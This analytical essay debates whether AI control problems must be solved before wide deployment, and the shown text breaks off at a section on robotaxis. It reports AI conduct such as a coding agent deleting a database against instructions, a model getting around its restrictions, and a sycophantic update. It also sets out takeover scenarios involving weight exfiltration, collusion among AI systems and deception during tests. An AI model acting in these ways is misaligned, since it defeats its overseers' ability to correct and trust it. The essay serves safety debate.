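# Must AI Control Problems Be Solved Before Deployment at Scale?

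## What would it mean to solve the control problem before deployment?

The AI control problem is the problem of keeping artificial intelligence systems under human direction as they become more capable. It arises from how developers build modern AI. They train the language model behind a chatbot on very large amounts of text, then reward the behaviour they want, instead of specifying line by line what it will do. They can test the resulting system, but they cannot predict its future behaviour by reading its code. Companies now give such systems real work, with access to email, payments and other software.

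One camp holds that people must work out how to control AI systems before companies deploy them widely. Another holds that most control problems show up only in use, so developers should release systems in steps and learn as they go, an approach known as iterative deployment. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a good deal of it is about what "solved", "control" and "deployment" mean.

### Control, alignment and agents

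Control, in the broad sense, is people's ability to direct, correct, limit and stop an AI system. A shopkeeper who uses AI to reorder stock has control if she can tell it what to buy, cancel a wrong order, cap its budget and switch it off. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take many steps towards a goal with little supervision. For example, an agent asked to arrange a trip searches for flights, compares them and pays.

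Alignment is the property of pursuing what developers and users intend. OpenAI's agent Operator failed to do this when a user asked only for the cheapest option and it bought something, a case cited by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) in a study for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The purchase was annoying but easy to deal with. Loss of control is a much worse situation, in which people can no longer reliably constrain, correct or halt a system in time to prevent serious harm. In one scenario that Stix and colleagues take from earlier work, an AI locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and the system resists removal even after people start taking machines offline.

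Alignment and control are separate lines of work. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has a team for each, according to a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026. The alignment team funds research into, roughly, how to give AI systems the right goals. The control team assumes that this may fail and designs safeguards, such as AI monitors that flag suspicious behaviour for a human to audit. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" more narrowly, for measures that work before or during operation, and uses "oversight" for later review and for governance. Under these definitions, a manager who reads a system's logs the next morning has oversight of what it did but not control.

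People can also lose control of an AI system that does not resist them. The same House of Lords Library briefing distinguishes active loss of control, where a system undermines human authority, from passive loss, where people stop supervising the system because its decisions come too fast or seem too complicated, or because they trust it too much.

### What a developer can take back

Deployment means putting a system to real use, and it usually happens in steps. A company may use a model internally for months before any customer sees it. The last possible step is to publish the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it.

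| Step | Who can run the system | What the developer can still undo | What stays done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | It can stop every copy, retrain the model or delete it | Changes the system has already made to code, data or later models |
| Limited release | Chosen testers and customers | It can close each account, and it knows whom to warn | Harm at those customers, and whatever they have kept of the output |
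| General release | Anyone who signs up, through the developer's servers | It can change, restrict or withdraw the model for everybody | Actions taken in users' names; a withdrawal also hurts businesses that rely on the model |
| Open weights | Anyone with a copy and enough hardware | Nothing, for copies that people have already downloaded | The model itself, including versions whose safeguards users have removed |

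The table includes two kinds of undoing. Stix and colleagues distinguish between stopping an AI system from doing further damage and stopping the damage it has already started. They compare this to a row of dominoes, where someone may be able to halt the cascade but doing so does not stand the fallen ones back up. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can usually stop the system from doing more damage, but whether anyone can stop the damage already under way depends on what the system was connected to.

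Using a model only internally is not automatically safe. Stix and colleagues list AI research itself as a high-stakes setting, along with the military and critical infrastructure. A model that writes the code for its successor could pass on a fault before the public has heard of either model. If a model or a thief copied the weights to outside machines, the developer would be in much the same position as if it had published them, though it never decided to. People who argue that control problems must be solved "before deployment" therefore need to specify which step they mean, such as internal use or public release.

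### Where the demand came from

The idea that advanced AI would succeed only if people could control it predates the technology. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) described a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

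Good's proviso is odd because it relies on the machine itself to supply the method of control. He was not asking anyone to wait, and he wrote in the paper's abstract that human survival depends on building the machine early. Five years before, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had been more pessimistic, warning that people might react too slowly to control fast machines at all.

The demand for a solution first became prominent with *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014). The book is about intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many fields, and the control problem is how to control what one would do. *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, Reason's review of the book, argues that the problem must be solved first because a superintelligent system, once running, would resist changes to its final goals, so people would get only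 one chance to set them. In a talk the next year, Bostrom described safety as an extra challenge on top of building superintelligence. He worried that somebody would work out how to build it without working out how to make it safe, according to a passage published by CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk. He also conceded, in the Daily Grail's transcript, that people might not be able to solve the entire problem in advance.

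Not everybody accepted the premise. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, admired the book but collected doubts about the explosion. The economist Robin Hanson could see no plausible way for one project to improve vastly faster than the rest of the world. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, thought AI might run into a wall of complexity. (Bengio went on to lead the International AI Safety Report, which treats loss of control as a risk worth governments' attention.)

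Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, accepted that nobody had solved the control problem but argued that this was no reason to delay. If nobody can yet build a car battery with a range of 600 kilometres, we still know that it will come from more of the work battery designers already do. Agar expected progress in AI to solve the control problem in the same way, so slowing AI would also slow the solution. The comparison holds as long as a failed attempt at control does about as little harm as a flat battery.

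In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell shifted the argument from timing to design. Engineers normally give a machine a fixed objective and judge the machine by whether it achieves that objective. If the objective omits something people care about, a more capable machine does more damage in pursuing it. Russell proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want and learn it from human behaviour. This uncertainty gives a machine some reason to accept correction. On this view, delaying the deployment of a badly designed system achieves little unless someone changes the design.

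By 2026 there was also disagreement about whether to delay the development of superintelligence or its full deployment. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, to delay development until 2040. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considered only the interests of people now alive and found that many sets of assumptions favour moving quickly to the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Both approaches include safety work before deployment.

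### Four meanings of "solved"

In the strictest sense, solving the control problem before deployment means proving that a system is safe. Engineers routinely do this for narrow machines. A fuel injector works too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers model the device and the situations it can encounter, then set its limits in advance. But as Manheim and Homewood explain, this method depends on a known system, sufficient feedback and a bounded range of action. An agent that answers email from strangers faces an open-ended range of situations. Manheim and Homewood point to research on provable guarantees for AI, but still think it far from clear that anyone can ever robustly control the most advanced systems.

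A weaker standard is a safety case, which is safety engineers' term for a tested argument that risk is below a stated level. The developer names a tolerable risk, presents evidence that the system stays below it, and lets critics look for flaws in the reasoning. For AI, the first difficulty is setting that level. Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which abilities a system needs to cause loss of control, or on the point at which any of them becomes dangerous.

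"Solved" can also mean that people have reliable ways to catch failures and reverse them. A RAND report commissioned by the British government takes this approach. According to the House of Lords Library's summary, it recommends agreeing on criteria for detection, writing escalation protocols, and preparing containment that is quick and flexible. This approach assumes that failures will happen and that safeguards must be good enough to deal with them. Putting a person in the loop does not guarantee adequate safeguards. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which the human is there to tick a box and has no real power to decide otherwise.

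Sometimes people use "solved" to mean only that there is a plan, with staff and a budget. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, discussed the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence in an interview that Tom Reed recorded in June 2026. The plans are broadly similar, and Irving thinks they could work, but he says nobody has the strong argument that they will work, which a safety case would require.

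In 2025 a coding agent wiped a company's production database despite instructions to change nothing. Suppose its developer wants to sell an improved version to 100,000 companies, each of which would give it 100 tasks a day. Must the developer solve the control problem first?

If solving the control problem means proving that an agent is safe, that surely should not be required before deployment, because it would keep a useful tool off the market indefinitely over a fault that a good backup can repair. If it means having a tested argument that the agent is safe, that should be required, because even rare failures add up at scale. An agent that wipes one database per million tasks would wipe ten a day at ten million tasks a day. If it means being able to catch and reverse failures, that should be required too, and operators can do it at low cost by keeping backups where the agent cannot reach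 them and withholding permission to delete. A named engineer with a response plan also helps, but does not replace the backups.

If the same agent is connected to a regional power grid, it could cause harm that can't be undone, such as harm to hospital patients during a night without electricity. Catching and reversing its harmful actions still helps, but no longer protects against the worst outcomes, so the developer needs a much better argument beforehand that they won't occur.

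### How bad, and how hard to stop

Stix and colleagues tried to grade such differences. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They sorted failures by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

Deviation, the lowest category, covers small harms that people can contain easily, such as the deleted database and the unwanted purchase. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses, a figure adapted from an American assessment of national risks. None of the 12 scenarios falls in this category, since even the least expensive would cost around $30 billion. Eight of them are cases of Bounded Loss of Control, where the damage is great and containment is difficult but possible, perhaps at great cost. The other four end in human extinction, which is Strict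 Loss of Control because no later action could repair it.

The scale helps resolve an inconsistency between the official definitions of loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that includes the deleted database. The International AI Safety Report requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which excludes that case. Stix and colleagues would not call a Deviation loss of control, although they accept that some Deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

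One weakness of the method is that the researchers used the same economic estimate for both measures, because they had no separate figures for persistence. Their graph therefore cannot show a very costly failure that someone could stop in a minute, or a low-cost one that nobody can stop. Those are the cases where it matters most whether a safeguard has to exist in advance. They suggest further research on this.

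Stix and colleagues also claim that solving alignment would not be enough. As companies and governments give capable systems more access in riskier settings, society reaches what they call a state of vulnerability, in which one malfunction could set off a loss of control. That malfunction could be misalignment, or it could be what they call pure malfunction, where a system simply breaks. For example, users of the older models GPT-2 and GPT-3 found that a question about the odd string "SolidGoldMagikarp" could produce an explanation of the word "distribute". The string was so rare that the models had never properly learned it. The fault did not come from a bad goal, and nobody had known it was there. Since engineers tend to learn of such faults only when they occur, no one can show beforehand that a system has none.

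That much is convincing. Stix and colleagues also expect that, once society is in that state, most paths eventually lead to loss of control, because "every deployment is a roll of the dice". Whether they do depends on how the risk changes over time. With a constant risk of one in a thousand each year, the chance of avoiding harm for a thousand years is about 37%. If the risk starts at the same level but halves every year, the total risk over all future time stays below 0.2%. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether people learn from small faults faster than they give AI systems new powers. Pure malfunctions are probably the easier kind of failure to contain, since a system that is merely broken has no particular reason to resist repair. But a broken system on a power grid or in a weapons system might do enormous harm before anyone could repair it.

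Whether control problems must be solved before deployment at scale therefore depends on whether people can foresee the failures, whether they can reverse them, and whether they can do so in time. The answers will differ between systems and uses.

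## Is there a failure that leaves no second attempt?

People usually learn to control a technology from its failures. Steam boilers burst, so engineers fitted better safety valves. The main argument for solving the AI control problem before deployment at scale is that this stops working once a failure can prevent a second attempt.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) quotes the central passage in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. Yudkowsky meant the first time anyone operates an AI intelligent enough to kill everybody if it is misaligned. More generally, a first critical try is the first time that nobody could correct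 a failure of control afterwards. With unlimited retries, Yudkowsky wrote, people would find out within a hundred years which bright ideas actually work.

The argument has four steps:

1. Someone will eventually run an AI system, or a group of them, that could stop people from correcting it.
2. If that system turns against people, they do not get another attempt.
3. Its situation will differ in important ways from every earlier test, because people had to be able to survive those tests.
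4. So whatever people learned from weaker systems has to be enough.

Nothing here requires the AI to win overnight. Nor does Yudkowsky ask for a mathematical proof of safety, which he considers impossible in principle.

### Two space probes and a line of forts

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, defends the argument with three cases from history. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

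The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. No technician could reach it, but NASA's engineers had foreseen problems like this and built the lander to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to stop the battery from draining too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. Engineers worked out where the antenna might be pointing and tried to make contact, but they never heard from the lander again.

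A repair mechanism can also break. NASA could fix many faults over the radio link, but not a fault in the link itself. In AI, the equivalents are the off switch, the monitoring software and the developer's ability to retrain a model. An agent that looks after a company's servers might clear out some old accounts and, without any hostile intent, delete the one that engineers use to stop it. An AI that wanted to avoid correction would be worse, because it would look for that account.

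NASA launched the Mars Observer probe in September 1992 at a cost of $813 million. It flew for 330 days and went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that a valve had leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which built up in the feed lines in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience with earlier probes, could test parts in a vacuum chamber, and knew the relevant physics almost exactly. But no test on Earth could reproduce eleven months of weightlessness. Yudkowsky uses the case to argue that good theory and careful testing reduce the differences between testing and real use but don't eliminate them. He adds that AI developers understand the inner workings of their models far less well than NASA understood its probe.

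A former aerospace engineer who commented on Yudkowsky's essay recalls that about half of the cubesats (very small satellites, some of them university projects) launched up to about 2009 never made contact or went silent within days. The failure rate later dropped to around 20%. He credits this mostly to companies that launched many copies of one design, and to beginners who could now buy parts that had already flown, so that less was new on a team's first flight.

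Yudkowsky's other case is the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building along its borders in 1929. French planners defended the Ardennes forest more lightly because they expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through it, which would leave time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans got through too quickly for that, and France fell.

Some of the lessons French commanders drew from the First World War were wrong. The German invasion of 1940 came one battalion after another, but France had no time to rebuild its defences between them. France could survive losing some of the many separate engagements, but it had only one attempt at the war as a whole. Yudkowsky mainly argues against the idea that small, survivable failures let people retry the whole project.

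This history is debatable. Another commenter, relying on military historians, points out that France built the Maginot Line to push a German attack into Belgium, where the French army could meet it in one decisive battle. The line did divert the attack, but the army lost the battle. Yudkowsky replied that French war games had exposed the weakness, that commanders had dismissed it, and that this was enough to lose the war.

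The more serious problem with the comparison is that Germany also had only one attempt, and it won. Having a single attempt makes a failure permanent but doesn't determine how likely it is. France regained its independence in 1944 because it had allies abroad who were still fighting, but humanity as a whole has no such allies.

### Learning something and learning enough

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answered the 2022 essay within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He accepts that there is a critical try, but objects that Yudkowsky often conflates this with the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from earlier failures. Christiano thinks they can learn a lot by ordinary trial and error on systems too weak to do great harm.

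Deception is a good test of this disagreement. Yudkowsky's list includes the worry that an AI will behave well only to fool its developers, and that many other problems will stay hidden until after deception has appeared. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance. He argues that solving it would let them go on to study the other problems, while failing to solve it would be fatal even if those problems never appeared.

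Carlsmith adds that a critical try need not be frightening. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water makes one, because if the water contained deadly poison, they could not learn from the mistake. People drink anyway because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get hard technical things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer but similar enough situations until they have good reason to expect success. For Carlsmith, the real worry about AI is that this kind of practice might not work, and that claim needs its own argument.

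Yudkowsky replied in 2026 that he never said people would learn nothing. NASA learned much from its earlier probes and still lost the Mars Observer. He argues that people must learn enough, and gives a reason to doubt that they will. You cannot find out whether someone is safe with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars. Even if the person does not change, they can work out when stealing is worthwhile. Similarly, an AI that reasons correctly will conclude that it cannot defeat humanity during a safe test, and may behave well during the test for that reason.

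An honest borrower and a patient thief would both repay the ten dollars, so more loans of that size wouldn't help a lender tell them apart. The lender would need other evidence, such as the thief's diary. For AI, the closest equivalent is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. A commenter from the AI Futures Project, responding to Yudkowsky's essay, puts much of his remaining hope in interpretability because it could reveal a dangerous plan before anyone carried it out. Someone replied that the company would fix any problem it found and, fearing a competitor, carry on until it ran into a problem it had missed.

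Christiano expects a smaller gap between safe and dangerous systems than Yudkowsky does. He writes that no foreseeable way of building AI requires a leap from low intelligence to high. Developers can keep training a system as its abilities grow, so each generation resembles the one before. One objection draws on the first atomic test, before which physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. One of Yudkowsky's commenters points out that setting off a bomb a tenth as powerful, and then one twice as powerful as that, would not have made the full-sized bomb any safer.

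Gradual progress helps when a weaker system has a weaker form of the same fault. Researchers can learn from a model that lies clumsily, for example. But if a fault appears only once an AI judges that it could overcome human control, earlier generations may show no sign of it, however small the steps between them. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky can settle by analogy which faults will appear early, because that depends on how real systems behave.

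Christiano also strengthens the case for preparation by conceding that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so the market will not force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the scientific problem only somewhat harder but the institutional one vastly harder. Chernobyl is an example of what he might mean. According to another commenter, at least two people had separately calculated, in classified reports before the accident, how a reactor of that type could explode. The authorities thought the technical fix too expensive for such a risk, and the manuals only told operators to avoid the dangerous conditions. But the control panel did not display the figure operators needed to do so.

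### When an AI could win if it tried

Carlsmith uses the idea of a decisive strategic advantage to say when a critical try would occur. An AI system, or a group of them, has this advantage if it could kill or disempower all humans. From then on, people depend on what the AI chooses to do, because it is no longer too weak to overpower them. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of this advantage.

| Kind | Example | How far people can avoid it, according to Carlsmith |
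|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI copies itself out of its developer's data centre, improves itself and overpowers everybody, including all other AI systems | They can, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to any single AI, and they should try |
| Coordinated | The AI that runs an army's drones makes a deal with the AI that is supposed to supervise it | Harder, but they can rely less on AI to restrain AI, and make it difficult for systems to coordinate |
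| Short-term correlated | War breaks out, and many unconnected AI systems grab money and servers in the same few days | Harder still, because the systems don't need to communicate |
| Long-term correlated | An AI escapes and spreads across server farms in one country, another does so elsewhere six months later, and this goes on until people have lost control everywhere | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to deal with one escape before the next |

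Avoiding one kind can create another. People may need a superintelligent defender to stop a superintelligent hacker, and a second AI to check the work of an assistant they cannot understand. No single system could then take over, but all of them together might if they agreed to. Carlsmith thinks it likely that some group of AI systems will eventually reach this position if development continues unabated.

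AI systems used to restrain one another would not necessarily collude. They may have no private way to communicate, and people can do some of the restraining with ordinary software or with defences whose workings they can check for themselves. Yudkowsky has little faith in balancing AI systems against one another. He argues that if nobody knows how to align any of them, they will negotiate a bargain that suits them all and leaves humans out. That is plausible if all the systems are misaligned, but if even a few reliably sided with humans, the bargain would be much harder to strike in secret.

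Blocking communication between AI systems does not prevent correlated attempts to seize power. A war or a natural disaster could make an attempt more promising for many systems at once. One system's visible attempt might have the same effect, if others join in to share in the gains or because they expect a crackdown. The danger depends heavily on how close together the attempts must be. People could mostly ignore it if uncoordinated systems all had to act at the same moment, but not if acting within a few weeks of each other would be enough.

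How one counts AI systems matters too. Carlsmith treats copies of a model as a single agent if they are working towards the same outcome in the world. By that count, a model running in a million offices could have a unilateral advantage even though no single copy could do much. (Copies can also fail together without sharing any goal, simply because they share a fault, which engineers call a common-cause failure.)

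A decisive strategic advantage may come gradually. In a footnote, Carlsmith allows that a takeover attempt's probability of success may rise from one system to the next without ever crossing a clear line. An AI's first attempt could also fail, since the AI has no practice at taking over the world. Yudkowsky's commenters disagree about how reassuring this is. Failed attempts might alarm governments into acting, but they might also be so feeble that companies treat them as ordinary security problems, while later systems learn from the mistakes.

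People could lose control without any AI having such an advantage. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay would call a new process critical if people are unlikely to stop it once it goes badly, whether because they can't or because they won't. A government that has handed its tax office to AI and dismissed the staff could in principle still turn the system off, but it would have no staff to take over. This is close to the passive loss of control that the House of Lords Library described, and keeping AI systems weaker than humanity would not prevent it.

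### What is true by definition, and what needs evidence

The second step of the argument, that people get no second attempt at controlling a system they can no longer correct, is true by definition. Extinction by asteroid would also leave no second attempt, and one of Yudkowsky's commenters asked what the phrase "one shot" adds, given that extinction is always irreversible. The best reply was that a try is critical when making it rules out another. If an asteroid is ten years away and a mission to deflect it fails, engineers face a time limit but can send a second mission. A shield built close to Earth would be a critical try, because they would find out whether it works only when the asteroid arrives. Launching a superintelligence resembles the shield, because the AI might prevent any later launch.

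Whether any system will ever be in that position is a factual question. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods could kill everybody, and would. Kraus replies in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) that intelligence is not the same as power. Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of Sable, a fictional AI that steals its own weights, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants. Kraus notes that many of these steps depend on someone's carelessness. Tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories would make several of them much harder.

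Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk, doubts that there is a fixed level of intelligence at which a system can take over the world, because success also depends on how people and other AI systems respond. She made this argument in a reply to *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), an essay that defends the book against her criticism. The biologists she consulted were extremely skeptical that anyone could develop the necessary biotechnology without many slow real-world experiments.

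The best evidence on this would come from measuring separately whether a model can copy itself to outside computers and keep running there, whether it can hide what it is doing from a competent monitor, and how long defenders take to find it. Success at any one of these tasks would fall far short of a decisive strategic advantage. If a model really tried and repeatedly failed at all of them, that would be good evidence that it doesn't have such an advantage. Real incidents also help, such as the one in July 2026 involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models.

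The claim that the critical situation will differ from every earlier test is partly true by definition, because a test that people are sure to survive differs in at least that respect from a situation that could kill them. How much the difference changes an AI's behaviour is an empirical question, and most of the criticism of the book concerns this. Collier's review, Asterisk's *More Was Possible* (2025), took the book's case to depend on a sudden intelligence explosion. She later withdrew that wording as too extreme, but still holds that the argument needs a sharp break between the first dangerous system and everything before it. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* (2025) likewise argues that the book still reflects its authors' older picture, in which AI takes off quite suddenly.

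Defenders of the book answered Collier that Sable has no wholly new abilities and is only better than earlier models at solving problems and getting around obstacles. Collier replied that lessons from the earlier models should then help contain it. One defender pointed to the book's record of safeguards that failed when conditions changed. In late 2022, for example, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, and in 2024 users could still get around the training by asking in Portuguese. Collier answered that supervision has also worked in many cases.

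Both sides can cite the Portuguese example. A safeguard broke in a setting that its designers had not trained for, much as Yudkowsky would predict, yet people noticed and the companies could still correct it. A systematic count of failures would be better evidence than such stories. Researchers could take each safety method that worked on one generation of models, apply it unchanged to the next, and record how often it failed and whether anyone had predicted the failure. If methods usually carry over, and the exceptions come with some warning, Christiano's expectations look reasonable. A run of silent failures would favour Yudkowsky. Any such count could miss failures, because a model that recognises a test might pass it for that reason alone.

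Kraus quotes the book's online supplement, which says that an AI people can safely test "is operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. He finds no clear explanation of why the break between the two should be so clean. Without a clean break, he argues, using each generation of AI to make the next one safer could remain useful.

The book's argument doesn't fully support its claim that people will not have learned enough. In a comment on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill asked how anyone can be so confident that present safety work, if it is insufficient rather than irrelevant, will stay insufficient even with extra time and help from much better AI. He puts the risk from AI between 1% and 10%, depending on what one counts. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar objection to the 2026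 essay. He accepts that there will be critical tries, but expects preparation with weaker systems to change the odds substantially, and says Yudkowsky has not engaged with the best reasons for thinking so.

These criticisms are right that doom is not nearly certain, but they do much less to weaken the case for preparing in advance. An engineer who thought a dam above a city had a 5% chance of bursting would not put it into service and hope to learn from the result. MacAskill wants work on many safety measures at once, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. He disagrees with the book mostly about how likely the catastrophe is and whether only a global halt would make a difference.

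### More than one critical try

The commenter from the AI Futures Project suggests treating both "first" and "critical" as matters of degree. Launching a new crew in a capsule identical to ten that have already carried astronauts to the space station is barely a first try, while launching the first rocket to reach orbit clearly was one. He expects the important moments in AI to be closer to that first orbital launch. The system will probably have a new design or new training, and it may be able to tell that it is really running a company's research and not being tested in an imitation of that work. It may also change its goals after long discussions among thousands of its own copies.

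He also expects several such moments, because each generation of AI would help to build the next. If each critical attempt had a one-in-three chance of failure, the risk of at least one failure in two attempts would be 56%. Even with a 5% risk per attempt, the risk over ten attempts would be about 40%. These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. If a method that works once tends to keep working, later attempts are safer than the first and the total risk is lower. The series also ends if AI systems become good enough at alignment to take over the job safely. Yudkowsky allows for something like this. He would count it as a victory if AI systems could keep the world stable and were wise enough to notice that they could not yet align a successor.

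Most AI systems that companies release today are nowhere near a critical try. If an agent wipes a database, people can still restore the data and change the agent. But a system with a decisive strategic advantage might never reach the public. In the scenario that worries the commenter most, the AI turns against its developer while running research inside the company, so a rule that applied only at public release would come too late. Carlsmith also warns that the developer might not know that the critical moment had come.

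The same commenter suggests two ways to make such a moment less dangerous. Developers can make it less of a first try by running large, realistic tests that the AI does not recognise as tests. They can also make it less critical by adding layers of monitoring and redundancy, so that a failure at one point is not a catastrophe. A strategy called "bumpers" relies on such overlapping safeguards to keep trial and error possible. This works only if at least one safeguard survives whatever disables the others. Viking 1 had no such backup, because the mistaken command turned away the only antenna its operators could have used to correct the mistake.

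## Can trial and error after release replace a solution beforehand?

After almost every AI failure so far, people have been able to fix the system and try again. Supporters of iterative deployment argue that if developers release AI in small enough steps, failures will stay fixable and nobody will need to solve the whole control problem in advance.

### The case for learning in use

OpenAI once took nearly the opposite view. In 2019 it held back GPT-2, a language model that is weak by today's standards, because it worried about malicious uses. At the time it expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, earlier systems are useful mainly for practice, and developers should treat them with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025)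 explains that OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of gradually more useful systems, and so thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

Real use turns up faults that testers didn't think of. In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff a new model that could work alone for very long periods, and the model found ways around its restrictions that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that looks at a whole session instead of one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour when staff replayed some of the earlier situations. The company then restored limited access. The replay was small, and OpenAI itself judged the cases that the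 safeguards missed to be minor. Still, the faults were found while only a few employees were using the model, rather than millions of customers.

Releasing AI in steps also gives the public time to adapt. A teacher who saw a chatbot write clumsy essays in 2022 had some time to rethink homework before chatbots could write good ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect organisations to adopt AI in steps. If a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they argue, its owner would shut it down at once, and nobody would put a system like that in charge of anything important. They doubt that anyone can reliably identify AI's risks before deployment, so they would rather prepare to limit the damage, which they call resilience. Some of their methods come from older kinds of engineering. For example,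 a circuit breaker halts a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and "least privilege" limits a system's access to what its task requires.

Early use would expose the paperclip robot because its faults are obvious, but it would not expose a system that ran errands honestly in order to win a bigger role. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, since defenders can examine the inside of a model and build defences that don't depend on its honesty. They leave military AI out of their argument and concede that an agent running almost every consumer device could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. Even their case for learning through use requires considerable preparation. Their 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, warns that governments must invest heavily in resilience or resort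 to harsher, less effective measures.

Some alignment researchers have also become more relaxed. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026). He writes that people "can fail at it many times and still be OK". He thinks no new model will gain a decisive strategic advantage, because new models need so much capital, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far followed one another very smoothly. That record is good evidence about the next model, but weaker evidence about a period in which AI does most of the research.

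Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, told Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. But he said they were still doing alignment "on easy mode", because the models weren't really superhuman yet.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had a different worry about the company's 2025 post. He thought it shifted the burden of proof, so that OpenAI would release a model unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI does say in the post that it may restrict a risky model to trusted users, or release only the tools the model has made. But a developer that expects to learn from release will always have a reason to release, and Brundage is right that somebody has to say in advance what evidence would be enough to stop a release.

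### The flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. Users complained widely that it supported what VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) calls "outright delusions and destructive ideas".

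By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days.

The fault came from several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model when users clicked thumbs-up and penalised it when they clicked thumbs-down. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

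OpenAI had tested the update before launch. It did well on automated tests of behaviour, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable test results and launched the update.

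This supports iterative deployment up to a point. Wide use revealed in about three days what the tests had missed, and because OpenAI ran every copy of the model, it could replace them all. But the small trial with real users was also a step in iterative deployment, and its results were misleading. People tend to like flattery, so asking them whether they like a model is a poor test of whether it flatters them. Users noticed this update because it was so effusive, but a less sycophantic version might have raised the model's ratings and remained in use.

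OpenAI considered the GPT‑4o update subtle and did not announce it in advance, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A developer can limit how much is new in a release or how many people receive it, and here OpenAI had limited only how much was new. It later wrote that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. OpenAI could withdraw the model, but that would not undo any decisions users had already made with its encouragement, such as quitting a job.

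Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for the company to deploy a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI's published rules for its models already had a section against sycophancy. The company has since promised to test for it, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the numbers look good, and to try some updates on volunteers first.

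### Robotaxis in closed lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has about as much control over its product as any AI company could want. It operates the whole fleet, so it can change the software in every car or take them all off one kind of road.

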